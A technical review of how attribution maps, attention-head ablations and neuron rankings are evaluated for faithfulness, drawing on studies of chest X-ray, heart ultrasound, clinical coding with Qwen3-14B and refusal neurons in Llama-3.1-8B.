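A doctor who uses an image classifier often sees a heat map next to its answer. The map colours the parts of the scan with the highest attribution scores, and the doctor checks whether they lie on the diseased tissue. Even if they do, the model may not have relied on that tissue. One early test of such maps used no ablation and was much less demanding than a test of whether the model relied on the highlighted areas.

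### Sanity checks for saliency maps

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The first compares a trained network's map with the map from the same network with random weights. The second compares it with the map from a network trained on the same images with shuffled labels. A map that reflects what the network learned should change in both cases. The maps of Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the plain gradient, hardly changed. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces the outlines in a picture without using any model. Such a map can look sensible whatever the network does, because the outlines belong to the object in the picture.

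Researchers usually score the first test by the rank correlation between the two maps, one of three measures listed in the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024). *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, a glaucoma study, found correlations of at most about 0.25, and every method passed. *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle* reports one method that failed. Randomising the network's last block changed the predicted class for between a third and two thirds of the images, but the maps still had correlations above 0.93 with the originals. The same study calls a pass "a weak guarantee", since a map can depend on the model and still miss the lesion.

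Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, show how weak the randomisation test is. They trained two chest X-ray classifiers on one hospital's images and tested them there and at two other sites. Their main maps came from Grad-CAM, which combines a network's internal feature maps according to the gradient of the class score. Both classifiers' maps passed the test, but the map's peak fell inside the radiologists' outline for at most 57.5% of findings, compared with 88.8% for points that radiologists marked themselves. *AutoSIGHT* (2025) reports that all seven saliency methods in an earlier chest X-ray benchmark also did much worse than human experts.

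Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether the maps could help detect the classifiers' mistakes. Between 47% and 66% of the findings that the classifiers flagged were false. For each flag, they measured how concentrated the map was on the chest, and how well this separated correct flags from false ones. At the training hospital, the AUC for the convolutional network was 0.484, slightly worse than guessing, compared with 0.646 for the size of the decision margin. Adding the map's score to a detector based on the model's confidence never raised the AUC by more than 0.011. More concentrated maps were slightly associated with false flags at the training hospital, but with correct flags at the Vietnamese site. A warning rule fitted at the training hospital therefore made the detector worse at the Vietnamese site.

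This is strong evidence against using the maps to warn of errors, but weaker evidence that they are unfaithful. A classifier can make a wrong prediction based on the right part of the lung, and a faithful map would still highlight that part.

Training can also move an attribution map onto the lesion without clearly changing what the model uses. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a brain-tumour classifier to give consistent maps when an image is flipped or cropped. The map's peak fell inside the tumour in 36% of images, compared with 27% without this training. But on three tests that remove or restore pixels in order of their attribution scores, one result improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. Tumour type in this dataset is partly predictable from the choice of slice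 and the surrounding anatomy, so a model could do well without using the tumour itself.

Pixel-removal tests can also be unreliable. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026), a study of breast MRI, blacking out patches made a random map look almost as good as the best method (0.355 against 0.346, where lower is better). When the researchers instead blocked the network's attention to the patches, the random map scored 0.512 and the best method 0.336. The black patches probably made the images so unlike normal scans that the choice of patch hardly mattered. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) similarly reports that a fall in confidence may show that the classifier used the removed pixels, or only that the altered image is strange.

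A matched control helps in checking attribution maps. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* describes classifiers whose maps highlighted text markers printed on the X-rays. The researchers swapped these markers between images of patients with and without COVID-19, then compared the effect with that of swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size.

### The left ventricle in heart ultrasound

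Han and Kim (2026), in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, applied this kind of control to models that read ultrasound videos of the heart. The models estimate the ejection fraction, the share of blood in the left ventricle that each beat pumps out. Experts have traced the ventricle in two frames of each video, so researchers can score an attribution map by its overlap, the fraction of the highlighted area that falls inside the tracing. The overlap does not show how the estimate would change if the ventricle were removed from the video.

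Han and Kim compared a transformer with a convolutional network. They divided each frame into a 7 × 7 grid, highlighted the cells above the 70th percentile of the attribution scores and computed their overlap with the ventricle. To find the overlap expected by chance, they put random maps through the same procedure instead of using the ventricle's share of the image. The chance overlap was 0.164 for adults and 0.124 for children, whose ventricles take up less of the grid.

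They then replaced the ventricle in all 32 frames with pixels drawn at random from elsewhere in the scan. Blacking it out would have created an artefact for the model to react to. As a control, they replaced an equal area outside the ventricle. If $\text{EF}_0$ is the original estimate, $\text{EF}_{\text{abl}}$ the estimate without the ventricle and $\text{EF}_{\text{ctl}}$ the estimate with the control area replaced, the model's dependence on the ventricle in one case is

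$$u = |\text{EF}_{\text{abl}} - \text{EF}_0| - |\text{EF}_{\text{ctl}} - \text{EF}_0|.$$

They also replaced the highlighted area outside the tracing, in case the map had found something useful that the tracing left out.

| | Transformer, adults | Convolutional, adults | Convolutional, children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, as a multiple of chance | 3.55 | 4.20 | 4.71 |
| Effect of replacing the ventricle, as a multiple of the control | 2.0 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
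| Cases where neither the ventricle nor the highlighted area matters | 62% | 13% | 17% |
| Overlap in those cases, as a multiple of chance | 3.39 | 2.42 | 2.42 |
| AUC for picking out ventricle-dependent cases by their overlap | 0.515 | 0.666 | 0.696 |

The two models differed by 18% in overlap but by a factor of three in the effect of replacing the ventricle. The transformer's maps highlighted the ventricle almost as much in cases where replacing it made no difference as they did overall. For the convolutional network, overlap was higher in children than in adults but dependence was lower, so a reader with only the overlap scores would have wrongly concluded that the model used children's hearts more.

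The figure of 18% is doubtful. Han and Kim report the transformer's raw overlap for three training runs, which average 0.497. Dividing by the adult chance level of 0.164 gives 3.03, not 3.55, which would make the gap 39%, still smaller than the ablation gap. The chance level may have been lower for the transformer's maps, but they report only one figure for adults.

The factor of three also needs caution, because some of the ventricle's larger effect could be a response to brightness. The inside of the ventricle is dark in the scan, and the replacement pixels come from the tissue around it, so replacing the ventricle probably brightens it. The control area gets pixels from tissue like its own. A second control that brightened an equal area elsewhere would show how much of the effect comes from brightness.

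A large effect also doesn't make the ventricle necessary for a clinical decision, unless it moves the patient's estimate across a treatment threshold.

#### Two frames or all of them

The natural frames to ablate are the two that have a tracing. When Han and Kim replaced the ventricle in only those frames, the transformer's estimate moved no more than when they replaced the control area, and in 95% of cases neither the ventricle nor the highlighted area mattered. When they altered all 32 frames together, replacing the ventricle had twice the effect of replacing the control area. The two-frame test alone would have wrongly suggested that the model ignores the ventricle, because the other 30 frames redundantly supplied the missing information.

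Han and Kim acknowledge that spatial redundancy could have the same effect. A model might get equivalent information from the myocardium, the heart muscle around the ventricle, and their method would then classify it as not using the ventricle. Replacing the highlighted area outside the tracing addresses only part of this concern. This replacement had an effect when replacing the ventricle did not in 3.3% of the transformer's cases and 4.8% of the convolutional network's.

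They ask researchers to report four things alongside overlap:

- The chance level, measured with random maps.
- The effect of replacing the annotated region and of replacing an equal-area control, with the number of frames altered.
- The reliability of that measurement, from two independent sets of random replacements.
- The AUC for using overlap to identify the cases where the model depends on the annotated region.

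The first two seem the most valuable. Reliability was 0.90 to 0.98, so the random draws had little influence on the result. The result could still be biased, because a replacement that always brightened the ventricle would also give a reliable answer. Han and Kim also recommend the AUC because it varied one-eighth as much as overlap when they retrained the transformer. But the three AUC values were 0.515, 0.508 and 0.513, and an uninformative score would also stay close to 0.5 on every run.

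### Attention heads and clinical codes

Saha Roy (2026), in *Characterize Then Distill*, ablated a model's internal components instead of parts of the input. The model, Qwen3-14B, has 1,600 attention heads. It read hospital discharge summaries and assigned diagnosis codes from a list of 5,651. It writes each code one character at a time, choosing one token at each step. For N18.9 (unspecified chronic kidney disease), it first picks the letter N, which stands for a broad clinical area. At a later character, it may have to choose between N18.9 and a similar code it has already mentioned, such as N18.1.

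The procedure went from quick estimates to exact tests:

1. At each choice, one backward pass estimated the effect of removing each head.
2. For the first letter of a code, Saha Roy then ablated the 40 heads with the largest estimates, along with 16 that had scored high on earlier summaries. Each head's output became its average over the summary.
3. The heads with the largest effects across all summaries formed one fixed set for each kind of choice. Saha Roy tested each set by removing it whole.
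4. As a test of sufficiency, Saha Roy copied the set's outputs into the model's run on another patient's summary, at a point where the model had made a different choice.

Necessity here is the share of the original margin that disappears. Recovery is

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{m_{\text{set}} - m_{\text{other}}}{m_{\text{all}} - m_{\text{other}}},$$

where $m$ is the margin for the first patient's choice, measured in the other patient's run with the set copied in, with nothing copied in, and with all 1,600 heads copied in.

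#### Subtracting the heads that matter everywhere

Some of the 1,600 heads will rank highest even if none of them specifically affects the choice. Saha Roy therefore ran the same procedure at random points in the model's ordinary prose, with a random letter as the supposed choice, and still found 309 significantly helpful heads and 282 significantly harmful ones. Many heads make the model's predictions sharper or flatter in general, which changes the margin of any letter at any point. To correct for this, Saha Roy subtracted each head's effect at the random points from its effect at real choices. As a check, Saha Roy made the same comparison between two halves of the random points and found no significant heads.

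The subtraction removes heads that matter in all text, but not those that matter whichever code the model writes. One head in the last layer ranked first for all three kinds of choice even after the subtraction. That head may explain little about why the model chose kidney disease instead of heart disease. Li and Subramani's comparison with circuits for other tasks was a stricter version of this control.

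#### The main results

The figures are medians over the summaries.

| Heads in the set | Margin lost: first letter | Margin lost: later characters | Margin lost: similar codes | Recovery: first letter | Recovery: later characters | Recovery: similar codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| 40 | 1.24 | 1.61 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
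| 100 | 1.60 | 2.21 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

Removing eight of 1,600 heads destroyed about 60% to 80% of the margin. Random sets of up to 100 heads never destroyed more than 26% or recovered more than 9%.

Saha Roy describes a loss above 1 as a flipped decision, which is slightly too strong for the first letter and the later characters, because the margin there compares the chosen character with all its rivals combined. If the chosen letter has a probability of 0.4 and two rivals have 0.3 each, the margin is $\ln(0.4/0.6) = -0.41$, but the chosen letter is still the most probable. For similar codes there is only one rival, so a loss above 1 does mean a flip. The median loss for these codes stayed below 1 even with 100 heads removed.

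The larger sets are also less specific than the random controls suggest. Removing the 100 lowest-ranked heads for the first letter destroyed 1.57 of the margin, almost as much as the 1.60 for the 100 highest-ranked. Some of the lowest-ranked heads have large effects on everything the model writes. Copying the 100 lowest-ranked heads into another summary gave a recovery of −0.33, against 0.96 for the top 100. An auditor who measured only the damage from removal could hardly have told the two sets apart.

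The top heads also cannot produce the choice on their own. When Saha Roy kept only the top set and averaged out every other head, the margin became negative at every set size. The heads are sufficient only to transfer a choice into a working network that is processing another patient's summary.

The model's choices were also often wrong, with an F1 score of only 0.168 against the hospital's own codes. These heads therefore explain what the model wrote, but not how to code a summary correctly.

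#### How good the gradient screen was

Saha Roy compared the quick estimates with exact ablation of every head at ten choices in one summary. The correlation was only 0.36, and the 20 heads with the highest estimates had 48% of the effect of the true top 20. Both figures were low because a software error blocked the gradient in every layer, so the estimates left out effects that pass through later attention layers. Fixing the error raised the correlation to 0.84 and the share to 92%. Contribution scores had almost no correlation with the exact effects.

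Saha Roy had already used the faulty estimates to help choose the sets in the table. The table's figures come from exact interventions, so the error could have led Saha Roy to pick weaker heads but could not have made weak heads look strong. When Saha Roy repeated the ranking for later characters on 50 summaries with the corrected software, 30 of the top 40 heads were the same. As with the faulty ablation that Huang found in GPT-2, the ranked list showed no sign of a problem. The error became apparent only when a later analysis, which scored heads over a stretch of 64 tokens, gave zero everywhere except at the last token.

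### Neuron rankings that are stable and wrong

A developer might prefer a quicker check, such as whether the ranking stays the same when computed from different data. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, tested whether this kind of stability is a sign of faithfulness. They compared methods for ranking neurons in language models, including methods used to study how models refuse harmful requests. (They define a neuron as the set of weights that produces one number in a layer's output.)

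For the general test, they removed the 30% of neurons that a method ranked lowest and measured perplexity, roughly the number of words the model's prediction is spread across. A faithful ranking should put dispensable neurons at the bottom, so removing them should raise perplexity only slightly. To measure stability, they compared each method's ranking from 8 passages of text with its ranking from 128.

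On Llama-3.1-8B, the most stable ranking was the least faithful. It multiplies the size of a neuron's weights by the size of its inputs. Its two versions had a rank correlation of 0.9998, but removing the neurons it ranked lowest raised perplexity to about 360,000, which is worse than guessing at random from the model's vocabulary of roughly 128,000 tokens. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes credit backwards through the network, gave the least stable ranking, with a correlation of 0.913. Removing its lowest-ranked neurons gave a perplexity of 830. For integrated gradients, the correlation was 0.965 and the perplexity after removal was 98.

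A likely reason is that the most stable score depends heavily on the weights, which are the same for every text. The edge detector has the same flaw, since its map doesn't change at all when the model does. Stability shows that a score doesn't respond to one particular change, which can happen because the score doesn't depend on what matters.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggested a Jaccard index of at least 0.8 as a threshold for stability. On Llama-3.1-8B, the most stable method (0.981) and a ranking by average activity (0.934) would have passed, though both were very unfaithful. Integrated gradients (0.756) and relevance propagation (0.635) would have failed. The comparison isn't exact, because Méloux and colleagues resampled data for a different kind of selection, but it suggests that an auditor should treat the threshold as a test of precision only.

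In the refusal test, the least faithful method was ranking by average activity, which was the second most stable method. Eswar and colleagues say that the most stable method was again the least faithful, but that method was not in the refusal test. Both tests still show that a stable ranking can be unfaithful.

### Redundancy and the three verdicts

The three audits differ in what the researchers removed and in what they compared it with:

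| | Heart ultrasound | Clinical codes | Neuron rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | A region of the image | Sets of attention heads | Sets of neurons |
| Replacement | Pixels from elsewhere in the scan | The head's average over the summary | Zero |
| Control | An equal area elsewhere | Random and lowest-ranked heads | Random neurons, in some tests from the same layers |
| Measure | Change in the estimate for each patient | Share of the margin lost or recovered | Perplexity and refusal behaviour |

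Redundancy could undermine the null results in the ultrasound study far more than the positive ones. If the convolutional network had other sources for the same information, replacing the ventricle would have had less effect, so the factor of 6.0 would understate how much the network uses it. But in the 62% of cases where neither area seemed to matter to the transformer, the model may have been able to estimate the ejection fraction from either the ventricle or the muscle around it. Replacing one at a time would then leave the estimate unchanged, just as if the model used neither. Han and Kim tested for redundancy between frames but replaced the two areas only separately. Replacing both together, and comparing the effect with that of replacing a control area as large as the two combined, would distinguish these cases.

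Saha Roy removed heads in groups, which reveals redundancy among heads that already rank high. The heads seem to work jointly, since recovery for similar codes rose from 0.05 with three heads to 0.69 with eight.

Another experiment found something like redundancy over time. For about a third of first letters, a prompt that forced the model to answer a few tokens before it wrote the code could already get the right letter from its reasoning. Removing 16 heads at that stage destroyed this early answer. But when the rest of the reasoning was left unchanged, the margin for the letter in its usual place fell by only 23% as much. The later heads could largely recompute the letter, so the earlier heads were necessary only for the forced answer.

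This study could still have missed dormant backup heads, because it chose its sets by scoring heads one at a time in the intact network. This matters little for the first letter, where removing 40 heads eliminated the margin in the median summary, but more for the choice between similar codes, where about a tenth of the margin remained after removing 100 heads. Ranking the remaining heads again with the top 40 removed, as in conditional co-ablation, would show whether any of them had taken over.

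Eswar and colleagues found redundancy by comparing two methods that both did well on the refusal test. The methods' top-ranked neurons overlapped little, with a Jaccard index of 3% to 6%, but either selection was enough to produce the effect under study. This is consistent with their conclusion, which is only that a selection is sufficient and does better than random neurons from the same layers. They say they did not test necessity. A safety auditor who took either list as the complete mechanism of refusal would miss most of the neurons on the other.

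Their general test removes a large group of low-ranked neurons together, so it can expose neurons in that group that back each other up, but not neurons that back up others outside the group. A developer who deletes the bottom 30% of neurons to make a model smaller might therefore see no change in its behaviour, even after deleting backups for the neurons that remain. The loss would become apparent only when a later edit removed the neurons that the deleted ones had backed up.
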